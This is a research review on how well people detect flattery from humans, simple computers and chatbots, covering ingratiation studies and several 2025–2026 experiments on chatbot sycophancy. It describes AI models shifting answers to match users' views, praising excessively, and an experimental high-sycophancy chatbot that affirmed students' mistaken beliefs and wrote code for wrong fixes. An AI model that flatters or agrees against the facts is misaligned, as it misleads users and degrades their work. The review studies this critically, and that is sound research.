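Customers become suspicious of a salesperson's compliment when they think of the sale. Most chatbot conversations involve no sale, and the model has no aims to suspect. A chatbot's compliment is therefore more like a salesperson's compliment after the purchase, the condition in which busy targets were more trusting than observers.

The company that made the chatbot wants people to enjoy the product, come back and perhaps pay for it. Sun and Wang cite OpenAI's acknowledgement that optimising GPT-4o for short-term satisfaction had produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A user who suspects that a chatbot flatters because its developer wants happy customers is roughly right, even if nobody at the company intended the flattery.

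Knowing that a developer wants to keep its users does little to help people judge individual replies. A salesperson's commission gives a customer reason to doubt a compliment about a coat, but not directions to the fitting room. The developer's motive applies to every reply, including the honest ones. It is also a reason to make the answers accurate, since people may abandon a chatbot that misleads them. Thinking about this motive would mostly make users more likely to suspect every reply, and their d′, which measures how well they distinguish flattery from honest replies, might not improve.

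Users would gain more from knowing how sycophancy works: an answer may shift towards a view or hope they have expressed. They would then know to check replies that follow a hint and agree with it. But this is closer to knowing a tactic than knowing a motive. According to Chen Xing's summary, Campbell and Kirmani found that bringing motives to mind made people suspicious, while bringing persuasion tactics in general to mind did not do so effectively. If that holds for chatbots, the most useful knowledge about sycophancy may do little to make users suspicious.

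### Predictions for a flattering chatbot

Both theories predict that observers will detect sycophancy better than targets, but for different reasons. If the advantage comes from spare attention, as Campbell and Kirmani argue, observers should have it whatever they think about the subject. If it comes from checking the content, only observers who disagree with the user should have it, because an observer who also believes in boiling the stew will be as easily satisfied as the cook. An experiment could separate the two explanations by recruiting observers from both sides of a question and keeping half of them busy. It would also need to include honest replies alongside sycophantic ones, because observers in the sales experiments were more suspicious of a flatterer but not necessarily more accurate.

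Busy users should miss more sycophancy than users with time to think. Du and colleagues propose a similar model, in which people judge a flattering reply either quickly, using rules of thumb such as trusting whatever fits their beliefs, or slowly, by asking whether the praise is warranted. People can switch from quick to slow judgment when a reply conflicts with their experience or with another source. But a plain reply that agrees with them gives them little reason to switch, so extra time should help them spot extravagant praise more than sycophantic agreement.

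The last prediction concerns combinations of cues. Drawing on earlier research, Sun and Wang suggest that social cues add up towards a threshold at which users perceive intent. A user may accept either a compliment or a change of position in their favour on its own, but the two together may trigger the user's persuasion knowledge and make the chatbot seem calculating. Sun and Wang left this as an open question because other research suggests that friendliness and agreement each increase trust, so the two together might increase it further.

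A reader who became suspicious only when a reply combined praise with agreement would do fairly well on the four replies about the stew. They would flag the gushing "Ten minutes at a rolling boil will sort it out" and would not flag either honest reply, even the warm one, but they would miss the plain "Yes". They would also distrust a correct answer if another cook, who had put the stew in the fridge within an hour, asked whether it was safe to reheat the next day and was told "Great thinking! Yes, heat it until it's steaming all the way through".

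## How well do people see through flattery from people and simple computers?

Psychologists were studying flattery decades before today's chatbots existed. They usually treat it as a form of ingratiation, which is behaviour intended to make oneself liked, such as agreeing with people or doing them favours. Most of their experiments measure how much people like or believe a flatterer, rather than their sensitivity, which is the ability to tell flattery from sincere praise. The two can differ because people sometimes like someone they know is flattering them, or suspect someone whose praise is sincere.

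### The more to gain, the more suspect

In a 1964 book on ingratiation, the psychologist Edward Jones described what psychologists now call the ingratiator's dilemma. People have the most reason to flatter someone when they depend on that person, but the dependence also makes their flattery suspect. For example, everyone in a meeting knows that a junior employee who hopes for promotion has a lot to gain by praising the boss's presentation.

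The social psychologist Roos Vonk writes in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* that whether an act is ingratiating depends on its motive. Someone who helps a friend study for an exam may be kind or may want to borrow the friend's car, and the help looks the same either way. According to Vonk, observers easily recognise flattery of a superior because the flatterer's dependence alerts them to a possible motive. So they rely on what they know about the relationship at least as much as on how the compliment sounds.

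*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined earlier studies of how well ingratiation works. Ingratiation slightly improved people's ratings of the ingratiator's performance and had a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked the ingratiator. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, a guide for people who want to earn more so they can donate more, lists Gordon's results from 69 studies by tactic. It reports them as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by their typical spread. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

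Flattery had an effect of 0.31, agreeing with the other person's opinions 0.23, and doing favours only 0.05. Apologising for a poor performance had a larger effect than any of these, at 0.59. A chatbot that apologises and abandons a correct answer therefore combines agreement with another tactic that works well between people.

Ingratiation worked less well when its purpose was obvious, but it still worked somewhat. Obviousness may also explain why the average effect was positive in laboratory studies but negative in the field, since the setting no longer predicted the effect once Gordon controlled for how transparent the ingratiation was. Colleagues who know each other well may notice a change in someone's behaviour that a stranger in a laboratory would miss.

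So people see through some flattery. But Gordon's figures are averages of how people evaluated ingratiators, and we can't tell from them how often a given person would have mistaken a sincere compliment for a tactic.

### What observers suspect

In *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998), participants judged a person who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates. They found this person extremely dislikeable and "slimy", and suspected an ulterior motive for the pleasant behaviour.

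That suspicion can arise without any bad behaviour towards subordinates. In *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates*, Vonk (1999) asked 129 people to rate 20 behaviours directed at either a superior or a subordinate. They rated likeable behaviours as less likeable when the behaviours were directed at a superior.

People may suspect an ulterior motive without looking for one. Ham and Vonk (2011), in *Impressions of impression management*, gave participants sentences such as "John volunteered to help paint his boss' house", which could mean that John is helpful or that he is ingratiating. They then used a relearning task, in which participants who had already thought "ingratiating" while reading about John should find it easier to learn to pair him with that word. Based on this task, they argue that people can infer ulterior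 motives as spontaneously as they infer other traits.

Observers also expect the target to share their suspicion. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports thirteen studies, with 4,612 participants in total, on how people judge leaders who do favours for flatterers. Participants often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery, and so judged the leader less competent. Rogers and colleagues note that a leader may understand the flatterer's motive and grant the favour anyway.

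None of this shows that observers are accurate. John might like his boss and enjoy painting, and readers can't tell from the sentence. If they view every kindness to a superior less favourably, their response bias has shifted towards suspicion, but they may be no better at telling sincere kindness from flattery (d′).

Participants in the first slime experiments had better grounds for their judgment because they could compare how one person treated two others. A flattered superior usually sees only how the person treats them. The best test for sycophancy in a language model uses a similar comparison, between the model's answers to users with opposite views.

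### Why targets judge flatterers more kindly

According to Vonk's encyclopedia entry, targets of ingratiation are less suspicious than observers and often don't notice it. The flatterer may not notice it either. Jones had noticed that such an exchange can leave both people feeling that they get along very well, and neither inclined to examine it more closely.

Campbell and Kirmani, who compared targets with observers in sales experiments, attributed the gap to attention, because targets are busy with the conversation. Vonk's 2002 article, *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, attributes it to targets' desire to think well of themselves, which flattery gives them a reason to do. Rogers and colleagues, who draw on that article, add that praise also fits the favourable opinion most people already hold of themselves, so they often don't question the motive behind it. Observers get no such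 benefit from a compliment paid to someone else.

Reciprocity is another possible explanation. People find it hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of them, and they may feel they owe the flatterer something in return. This would apply less to a chatbot if users do not believe it has an opinion of them.

If people miss flattery aimed at them only because they are busy, having time to reread a chatbot's reply should make them nearly as suspicious as observers. If they miss it because they want the praise to be true, they may use the extra time to think of reasons why it is. Vanity would also make them less suspicious of a chatbot that agrees with them, since it is flattering to be told you are right.

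Experiments by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, marketing researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, support the view that self-regard matters. They also raise a different problem, that flattery can work on people who have recognised it.

### Flattery that works after people have seen through it

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Chan and Sengupta gave participants a leaflet in which a fictional department store praised their sense of fashion. The flattery was very easy to detect, because the store had no way of knowing how they dressed and plainly wanted their custom. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised the leaflet as flattery with an ulterior motive.

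Chan and Sengupta distinguished two attitudes that a person can hold at once. The explicit attitude is the considered opinion people give when they have time to think and discount the compliment. The implicit attitude is the automatic reaction, which people may not know they have. To measure it, the researchers gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, and let others take as long as they wanted. HKUST (2010) reported that the rushed group gave much more favourable answers and even rated the store as more sincere. One of the studies involved 55 students, according to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*.

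Hurried answers measure feelings only indirectly, and rushed people may be less careful. A second experiment avoided that problem by asking participants to choose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for another store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later.

Right after reading the leaflets, participants were split almost evenly, as if seeing through the compliment had cancelled its effect. Three days later, the effect had returned. Chan and Sengupta argue that the considered opinion becomes harder to recall over time, while the automatic liking remains.

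In a third experiment, participants learned about drawbacks of the store, such as high prices and a limited range of clothes. Their explicit attitudes became less favourable, but their implicit attitudes did not. The researchers also varied how participants felt about themselves beforehand. Writing about a trait they valued in themselves made the flattery less effective, and writing about one they wanted to change made it more effective. People who already felt good about themselves apparently needed the compliment less, as Vonk's explanation of targets' leniency would predict.

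The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* advised managers to flatter even customers they hardly know.

The experiments suggest that chatbot users who recognize "What a brilliant question!" as empty praise may still prefer the chatbot that wrote it. But the coupon experiment concerns only whether people like a shop, not whether they believe its claims. Someone could return to a flattering chatbot because it is pleasant and still refuse to take its word about food safety.

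Implicit attitudes also make the evidence about observers harder to interpret. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied people who watched someone else receive a seemingly sincere compliment. The observers' considered opinion of the flatterer could be favourable, but their automatic reaction was negative. According to HKUST (2016), observers felt inadequate when they compared themselves with the person being praised, and the resulting envy made them dislike both that person and the flatterer. Observers' dislike of a flatterer is therefore not enough to show that they detected flattery. To test that, researchers have to ask them directly whether the praise was deserved or sincere, and check their answers.

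### Praise from a simple computer

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argued that compliments affect people even when they come from a machine. In 35 studies, they and their colleagues tested whether findings about how people treat each other also apply to how people treat computers and other media. For example, participants rated a computer's performance higher when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer asked, as if they were being polite to it.

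Participants did not believe that computers had feelings, and they were not aware of behaving as though computers did. Reeves and Nass concluded that such responses are automatic and occur in technology experts as well as novices. People can overcome these responses by reasoning, but it takes effort, and they tend not to do it when tired or distracted.

Fogg and Nass (1997) applied the idea to flattery in *Silicon sycophants*. Forty-one people worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received one of three kinds of feedback: praise they believed was sincere, praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, or neutral comments. Compared with the neutral group, those who knew the praise was unrelated to their performance felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated the interaction and the computer more highly. Their responses were similar to those of the people who believed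 the praise was sincere.

The researchers told participants which praise was empty, so the experiment tested whether knowing this helps, not whether people can detect it. Knowing apparently did not help with how the praise made people feel. However, with about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between sincere and empty praise, so the similar results don't show that the two had equal effects.

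Punya Mishra, an education researcher, found in 2006 that people also interpret a computer's praise less shrewdly than a person's. Praise from a person for an easy task can be insulting because it implies low expectations. Criticism after failing a hard task can be a kind of compliment because it implies high expectations. Mishra had a computer praise or criticize people on easy and hard tasks. In *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra (2024) recalls that participants took the feedback at face value and preferred praise whatever the task.

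This is discouraging for detection, because warm praise for a trivial achievement is one of the few signs of flattery that a reader can check without expert knowledge, and Mishra's participants did not think less of the computer for it.

A later experiment found more resistance to flattery. In Lee (2008), *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes*, participants played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. The computer gave either factual feedback alone or factual feedback with praise for their performance. Praise improved impressions of the computer only among women, and only when the computer used text with a cartoon character instead of synthetic speech. Praise also made participants more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less inclined to follow its suggestions.

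Lee's participants could therefore like a flattering computer more and rely on it less. This is hard to explain if "trust" is a single quantity, and it makes the pleasant feelings Fogg and Nass measured poor evidence that users would have believed the computer. Lee's participants did not necessarily become better judges, since they may have resisted right and wrong suggestions alike.

Familiarity with computers doesn't seem to protect people from flattery either. *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) describes an earlier study the two ran with Janet Wiles, in which experienced users responded to a computer's flattery much as people respond to human flattery. They tended to believe it, felt better for it and rated the computer's performance more highly. Inexperienced users did not show this pattern. Most people in an informal survey expected the opposite,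 that experienced users would be less likely to treat a computer as a person.

Other results cast doubt on Reeves and Nass's general theory. It predicts that people will be more open to a teammate's advice, and earlier experiments by Nass and colleagues had found this. In an experiment with 60 students, Johnson and Gardner told some of them that the computer was on their team. Experienced users rated the computer's information at 4.6 on average when it was on their team, compared with 6.1 when they worked alone, and its suggestions influenced them less. The researchers suggest that these users did treat the computer as a teammate, but as one that let the group down. If treating a computer as a teammate can either raise or lower trust, the theory does little to predict what users will do.

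In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), Evelien Heyselaar repeated one of the original "computers are social actors" (CASA) experiments and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that people may respond this way only to new kinds of technology. If so, the findings of the 1990s could apply to chatbots only until people get used to them. Chatbots' praise could also be more persuasive because it can be specific. Fogg and Nass's computer complimented users regardless of what they did, whereas a chatbot can mention the second paragraph of a user's essay and explain what is supposedly good about it.

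### Judging honesty from manner

Research on lie detection has a great advantage over most research on flattery because the experimenter knows who is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006), combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths as they heard or saw them, without training or equipment. The paper is the main source of the familiar figure that people judge correctly 54% of the time.

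Judges correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, a difference which the average does not show. These rates still give a d′ of only about 0.2, but they also show that people tend to believe what they hear.

People who watch someone flatter a boss tend to suspect insincerity instead. Neither tendency makes people better at telling sincere from insincere, but either can look like skill if the mix of cases suits it. With the same ability, Bond and DePaulo's judges would be right about 60% of the time if nine in ten statements were true, and about 48% of the time if nine in ten were lies.

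Two of Bond and DePaulo's other findings resemble those from the research on flattery. People judged their own conversation partners to be more honest than outsiders did, so targets are lenient about more than compliments. And people who were strongly motivated to be believed looked deceptive whether or not they were lying. This is a version of the ingratiator's dilemma that also affects honest people, since a sincere but nervous admirer with a lot at stake may sound as false as a schemer.

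Levine's truth-default theory (2014) explains the lean towards belief by proposing that listeners assume a statement is honest until something makes them suspicious. According to Levine, they can become suspicious because of an apparent motive to deceive, a dishonest-looking manner, an inconsistent message, a conflict with something they know, or a warning from a third party. He considers manner a poor guide to honesty and thinks people usually uncover lies through evidence, often well after the conversation.

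### When the flatterer is a language model

Readers of text cannot see a face or hear a voice, but this may matter less than it seems. Bond and DePaulo found that people judged lies better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see the speaker, so above-chance accuracy does not depend on watching the speaker's face.

A more serious difficulty is that the plain "Yes" about the stew gives the cook none of the prompts on Levine's list. The chatbot has no apparent stake in the answer, its reply is calm and coherent, and nobody else is in the conversation to mention the toxins. An effusive reply does give the cook one prompt, its odd manner, but whether the cook responds to it will depend on how odd gushing still seems in a chatbot.

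Lie detection also assumes that the speaker knows the truth and is hiding it, which is often not the case with flattery. Du and colleagues distinguish flattery from deception because a flatterer can use partial truths, praising someone's strengths and leaving out their faults. Some flatterers also believe what they say. The British Psychological Society describes research by James Westphal and Guy Shani on businesspeople who wanted a seat on another company's board and were about to meet someone who could influence the decision. Westphal and Shani suspected that ingratiation succeeds when the flatterer believes it, because a single forced smile can expose someone who is pretending. People who have developed a real liking for the other person don't need to pretend.

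Like this sincere flatterer, a model can flatter without hiding a contrary opinion. The 54% figure comes from a task in which liars were hiding something they could accidentally reveal, so it can't be used to estimate how well people detect sycophancy.

The knowledge that makes human flattery easiest to spot carries over least to chatbots. Du and colleagues note that flattery between people usually takes place within a known relationship, such as that of an employee and a manager, whereas a chatbot may be an assistant, an expert or a confidant within the same conversation. The user can't work out who depends on whom and adjust for it. The slime effect doesn't help either, because a chatbot that flatters a managing director will flatter an intern just as much.

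## Can people recognise sycophancy in someone else's chat with an AI?

Observers should be better at recognising sycophancy than the person in the chat, because they have more attention to spare and the AI isn't flattering them. They are also easier to study, because an experimenter can show many people the same transcript. In two research projects from 2026, people read an AI's replies to someone else and rated how sycophantic the replies were. They distinguished the most sycophantic replies from the least sycophantic very well, but it is less clear how much of that success came from tone.

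### Rating a stranger's conversation

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* describes a questionnaire that researchers at the University of Toronto built to measure sycophancy in conversations that have no right answer, such as those about relationships or moral dilemmas. They wrote 30 statements based on dictionary definitions and earlier research, and 291 people used them to rate a chatbot in a conversation about stress. The researchers then tried a shorter list on another 291 people and checked the result on 295 more. Each of the 877 participants read one conversation and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on every statement. In the second and third studies, the user was called A and the chatbot B.

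Eight statements survived, and people's answers to them fell into three groups, or factors.

| Factor | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | B supported A's view, did not dispute A's points and did not question A's assumptions |
| Obsequiousness | B flattered A too much, seemed eager to please and tried to win A's favour |
| Excitement | B seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to be talking to A |

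The researchers dropped the statements about sincerity and naturalness, partly because answers to them weren't consistently related to answers to the other statements. A chatbot apparently doesn't have to seem insincere to seem sycophantic, even though several dictionaries define sycophancy as insincere praise.

The second and third studies used conversations with a chatbot instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user's view. People rated the flattering version as far more sycophantic. The table shows the difference as Cohen's d and as the percentage chance that a randomly chosen rating of the flattering chatbot is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the challenging one.

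| | Second study: d | Chance | Third study: d | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.32 | 95% | 1.57 | 87% |
| Uncritical agreement | 2.17 | 94% | 1.36 | 83% |
| Obsequiousness | 1.85 | 90% | 1.26 | 81% |
| Excitement | 0.46 | 63% | 0.50 | 64% |

To get from d to the percentage, assume that both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width. The difference between two random ratings then follows a bell curve too, centred on d and √2 times as wide. The chance that the difference is above zero is

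Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For the overall score in the second study, 2.32 divided by √2 is 1.64, and 95% of the curve lies below that. If the two chatbots had received the same ratings, the figure would be 50%. The percentages are approximate because ratings on a five-point scale can bunch at the top. The flattering chatbot averaged 4.46 out of 5 for uncritical agreement.

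### Why enthusiasm separated the chatbots least

Excitement, the factor that depends most purely on tone, separated the two chatbots least. Its 63% is closer to chance (50%) than to the 94% for agreement.

People may still be able to notice enthusiasm. The challenging chatbot also scored 3.51 for excitement, above the midpoint of 3, so both versions may have sounded enthusiastic regardless of their instructions. Enthusiasm would then be a poor cue for telling them apart.

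Ratings by three language models complicate that explanation. The researchers had the models use the same eight statements to rate all 838 conversations from which they had drawn the ones people read. The models' excitement ratings differed by 1.85 to 2.21 points between the two chatbots, while people's differed by about 0.4. The models may have detected a difference in enthusiasm that people missed. But their ratings differed by about as much on the other two factors, so a single overall judgement of each chatbot may have influenced all their ratings.

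Obsequiousness also depends partly on tone, since flattery shows in the wording, and people were good at telling the chatbots apart by how obsequious they were. So compliments and eagerness to please were a much better guide for observers than enthusiasm.

The high figure for uncritical agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a reader only has to work out whether B disagreed with A to rate the three statements correctly. None of the statements is about whether the agreement was deserved, so a chatbot that agreed with a user who was completely right would score just as high.

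### Compared with what?

The comparison also made the task easier, because one version of the chatbot had instructions to challenge its user, whereas an honest chatbot would agree when the user is right. The researchers had confirmed in an earlier study that people saw large differences between the two versions in agreement, challenge and flattery, and they counted answers as correct when they matched the chatbot's instructions. Their results therefore show that people can tell a flattering chatbot from a challenging one, but it should be harder to tell a flattering chatbot from an honest one that happens to agree with the user.

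Even the challenging chatbot sometimes seemed sycophantic. If people had called a chatbot sycophantic whenever they gave it an overall score above the midpoint, and the scores followed a bell curve, people in the second study would have caught 97% of the flattering chats and wrongly flagged 31% of the challenging ones. In the third study, they would have caught 93% and wrongly flagged 45%. The wrong flags are partly explained by enthusiasm, which counts towards the overall score, because the challenging chatbot showed plenty of it.

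In the second study, the gap in uncritical agreement was also larger when the user discussed a moral question (1.97 points) than when the user discussed something personal (1.53 points). The difference came mostly from the challenging chatbot, which people rated as more agreeable in personal conversations (3.04) than in moral ones (2.39). A chatbot may challenge people more gently about their own lives, or readers may expect more sympathy in personal conversations and find it harder to tell sympathy from sycophancy.

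### Observers who trust enthusiasm and distrust flattery

The Toronto researchers also asked people how much they trusted the chatbot. People who rated it as more obsequious trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 in the second study and −0.34 in the third), while those who rated it as more excited trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). Ratings of its information followed the same pattern.

Uncritical agreement was almost uncorrelated with trust (−0.01 and 0.02). Observers clearly saw that one chatbot agreed with its user and the other didn't, but this did not make them more suspicious.

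These relationships are modest. A correlation of 0.25 means that differences in perceived excitement account for about 6% of the variation in trust. Distrust could also come first, because someone who distrusts a chatbot for another reason may be more likely to hear its compliments as flattery. Still, if observers react to tone this way, they would be wary of the gushing reply about the stew only to the extent that they found its praise excessive, and its cheerfulness would make them trust it more.

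### Five degrees of validation

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) tested where people start to find a reply sycophantic, using AI replies with five levels of support for the user. Comparing only two versions of a chatbot can show whether people notice a large difference, but not where that point lies. Yu and Rau used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to help write the replies and descriptions of the conflicts, which were set at work or in private life. Three specialists in how people use computers checked that the levels were distinguishable.

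| Level | Tone | Position towards the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Corrective, challenging | Questions or criticises it |
| Neutral | Restrained, impersonal | Neither supports nor opposes it |
| Affirmative | Polite, mildly warm | Supports it to a limited, socially appropriate extent |
| Sycophantic | Strongly approving, praising | Takes the user's side and reinforces it |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Effusive, deferential | Endorses it completely and glorifies it |

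One group of 501 people rated replies to the private conflicts, and another 502 people rated replies to the conflicts at work. Both groups used six statements, for example that the AI was only telling them what they wanted to hear, or that its praise seemed exaggerated. The participants were somewhere between observers and targets, because the first-person statements made them judge the reply as if it were meant for them, but the conflicts were invented.

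People rated replies as more sycophantic when the replies were designed to be more sycophantic. The ratings rose most between the affirmative and the sycophantic replies, so people distinguished sycophancy from support as well as from criticism, and their boundary was about where the researchers had put it.

Trust was higher for neutral or affirmative replies than for critical ones, but fell when the replies became sycophantic. Ratings of the AI's competence followed the same pattern. The fall was clearest for conflicts at work and disagreements about tasks, and milder for some private conflicts about relationships.

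People also tended to find affirmative replies the warmest, and more lavish support usually made a reply seem less warm. But in private conflicts about a relationship, perceived warmth rose again at the most extreme level. Yu and Rau suggest that someone in such a conflict may take even excessive praise as emotional support.

### Tone and stance moved together

Yu and Rau's replies become more flattering in tone at the same levels where their position becomes more favourable, so neither the warm, honest reply about the stew nor the plain, sycophantic one fits any of the five levels. The Toronto conversations have the same limitation, because one set of instructions told the chatbot to agree and flatter, and the other told it to challenge.

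A reader could therefore have sorted the replies correctly by tone, by stance or by both. For the same reason, trust may have fallen because people objected to the praise or because they objected to an adviser taking sides. The Toronto correlations favour the first explanation, since trust fell as obsequiousness rose but not as agreement rose.

Combining praise and agreement may also explain why the two questionnaires have different structures. Answers to Yu and Rau's six statements formed a single factor, whereas the Toronto statements formed three. If praise and agreement always increase together, people who notice only one of them will still give similar answers about both. One would then expect a single factor even if people see praise and agreement as quite different things.

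Both questionnaires also ask about sycophancy directly. Asking people whether a chatbot "showed excessive flattery" makes them consider the possibility, even if it would never have occurred to them otherwise. In Campbell and Kirmani's sales experiments, merely bringing persuasion motives to mind made people more suspicious. The high scores show what people can recognise when a researcher asks them to look, but they may notice much less when reading for another purpose. Yu and Rau's participants also read a series of replies, so they may have judged a lavish one partly by contrast with a restrained one before it.

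Neither project established whether the user deserved the support. Yu and Rau's five levels, for example, describe only the reply, regardless of who was right in the quarrel.

Observers agree less when they have to weigh the praise against what the user has done. In *Sycophantic Praise*, by Vennemeyer and colleagues, two experienced schoolteachers saw who the user was, what the user had written and how the AI had replied, but they had no training in what counts as too much praise. Their agreement with each other was 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with the researchers averaged 0.45. The teachers clearly recognised something in common, but they disagreed about how much praise was too much. Most people have had far less practice than teachers at judging how much praise a piece of work deserves.

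### A reply without its question

Researchers could hide the user's message so that readers have to judge the reply alone, without knowing what the user hoped to hear. Apparently nobody has tried this with people, but Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried it with software in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*.

The researchers first asked each of 17 language models whether everyday choices, such as cleaning up after a pet, were good or bad. They asked every question 30 times and kept the topics on which the model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. In a new conversation, the user expressed the opposite preference without giving a reason. The researchers labelled the reply sycophantic if the model switched to the user's side and non-sycophantic if it kept its verdict. This produced 290,460 labelled replies. Each label comes from comparing the reply with the model's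 usual verdict, so it doesn't depend on tone.

The researchers gave the software only the reply and scored it by the chance that it would rank a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so the results are comparable with the percentages for the Toronto ratings. The best program, a text classifier trained on thousands of labelled replies, averaged 70%. Two small language models without such training averaged 59% and 54%.

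Results differed widely between chatbots. The best classifier reached 88% on replies from the Mistral models but only 60% on replies from Google's Gemini models. Its performance also dropped on models that were not in its training data. Sycophancy can show in the wording, but someone who had learned to recognise it in one chatbot might have to learn again for another.

People might do better or worse than the software. The researchers told the models not to mention the user or the user's preference at the start of the reply, which removed obvious giveaways, such as "I like your choice", that ordinary replies often contain. But every reply stated its verdict, and a person would find it odd to read that cleaning up after a pet is bad, whatever the tone. Models larger than the two untrained ones might also detect more.

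### The same verdict in a different tone

The opposite approach is to keep the verdict fixed and change only the tone. Isley and colleagues did this with 200 people, using posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each participant saw five posts, each with two replies telling the user that they were in the wrong. One reply was the original, and the other was a version of it rewritten in more receptive language at nearly the same length.

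When a human commenter wrote the original, people rated the receptive version 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. When an AI wrote the original, the difference was only 0.13 points, probably because the AI's original was already quite receptive. People also thought the user would be more likely to listen to the receptive version, and they would rather take their own problems to its author.

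Automated tests of social sycophancy gave different results. When the researchers rewrote a larger set of human comments to sound more receptive, keeping the verdict in 97.9% of cases, the tests scored the receptive versions as considerably more sycophantic. But even people who thought the user was in the wrong preferred the receptive versions of the human comments by 1.66 points.

This is indirect evidence that readers can tell tact from deference, at least when they see two replies with the same verdict side by side. But the researchers asked which reply was better, not which was more sycophantic. People can like a compliment they know is flattery, as the department store's customers did, so readers could have rated the softer reply highly even if they found it ingratiating.

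Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, came closest to running the experiment that would settle the question. They chose four disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the person who posted but GPT-4o had not. For each dispute they prepared four replies. Two said the person was in the right, and two said the person was in the wrong. In each pair, one reply used GPT-4o's usual style and the other used the tone of a close friend. These are the same four combinations as in the stew example.

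Each of the 804 participants read one dispute, imagined having posted it, and read one of the replies. Those who read a reply taking their side rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale. The friendly tone made no difference to that rating, so it neither made the sycophantic verdict more persuasive nor gave readers an effective warning against it.

The participants then rated the reply's quality and how much they trusted the AI, but the researchers did not ask them whether the reply was too favourable to the person in the dispute. Asking that question about the sixteen replies could show whether readers judge sycophancy by the friendly tone or by the verdict.

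## Do people notice when an AI is being sycophantic to them?

Targets of human flattery tend to be less suspicious than observers, so chatbot users may well miss sycophancy that a stranger reading the same conversation would recognise. Few researchers have asked users whether they notice it. Most have measured whether people like, trust or follow a sycophantic chatbot, but these reactions don't show whether people noticed the sycophancy. The department store's customers, for instance, liked a leaflet even though they knew it was flattery.

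In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Naveed and Fain summarise the work as showing that human preference data can favour replies that agree with the user even when those replies are no more truthful. These preferences don't show whether people noticed the sycophancy. People may not have realised that the answer was wrong, or they may have seen that it pandered to them and liked it anyway. To find out which, researchers have to let people talk to a sycophantic chatbot and then ask what they noticed.

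### Two chatbots, one of them a yes-man

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied 24 undergraduates who had learned some machine learning but were not experts. They averaged about three correct answers on a five-question test of the basics. Each student had to repair two faulty programs, one that predicts who earns a high income and one that picks out good wines. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, such as training data in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one.

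The students used a high-sycophancy chatbot for one program and a low-sycophancy chatbot for the other, and had 10 to 15 minutes for each. Nobody told them the chatbots differed. They first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, and the researchers encouraged them to share these ideas with the chatbot. In earlier trial runs, students who simply asked what was wrong with the code revealed few beliefs for a chatbot to agree with, and the two chatbots behaved much alike.

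Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, read each question and listed the student's likely beliefs and mistakes. The chatbot received this list but not the solutions. The low-sycophancy chatbot had no instructions about agreement, and given the list, it tended to correct mistakes without being told to. The high-sycophancy chatbot had instructions to always affirm the student's beliefs, never correct the student or give hints, and supply code for a wrong method if the student asked for it.

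The researchers wanted the chatbots to differ in how much they agreed with users, but not in ability or tone. They tested both chatbots on 80 questions that contained a misconception. An automated judge found the high-sycophancy chatbot more validating in 90% of cases and the low-sycophancy chatbot more accurate in 68%. On 80 open questions without a misconception, the judge found no significant difference in validation or accuracy. The chatbots also scored about the same on general computer science tests.

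They were less successful at matching tone. When a question contained a misconception, a program that classifies sentiment found significant differences in how positive and how negative the two chatbots sounded. The students therefore had some difference in tone to judge by, though it was much smaller than the difference between gushing and plain speech.

Students did much better work with the low-sycophancy chatbot. On a scale from 0% (the faulty program) to 100% (the researchers' own repair), they averaged 49.3% with the low-sycophancy chatbot and 4.8% with the high-sycophancy one, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They were about as likely to put mistaken ideas to one chatbot as to the other, and about as likely to follow its advice. But over-reliance, in which a student acted on bad advice, took up 47.4% of the work with the high-sycophancy chatbot and 3% with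 the low-sycophancy one.

One student asked the high-sycophancy chatbot about an idea unrelated to the real errors. The chatbot confirmed the idea and wrote code for it, and the student spent several more turns trying to get the code to run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

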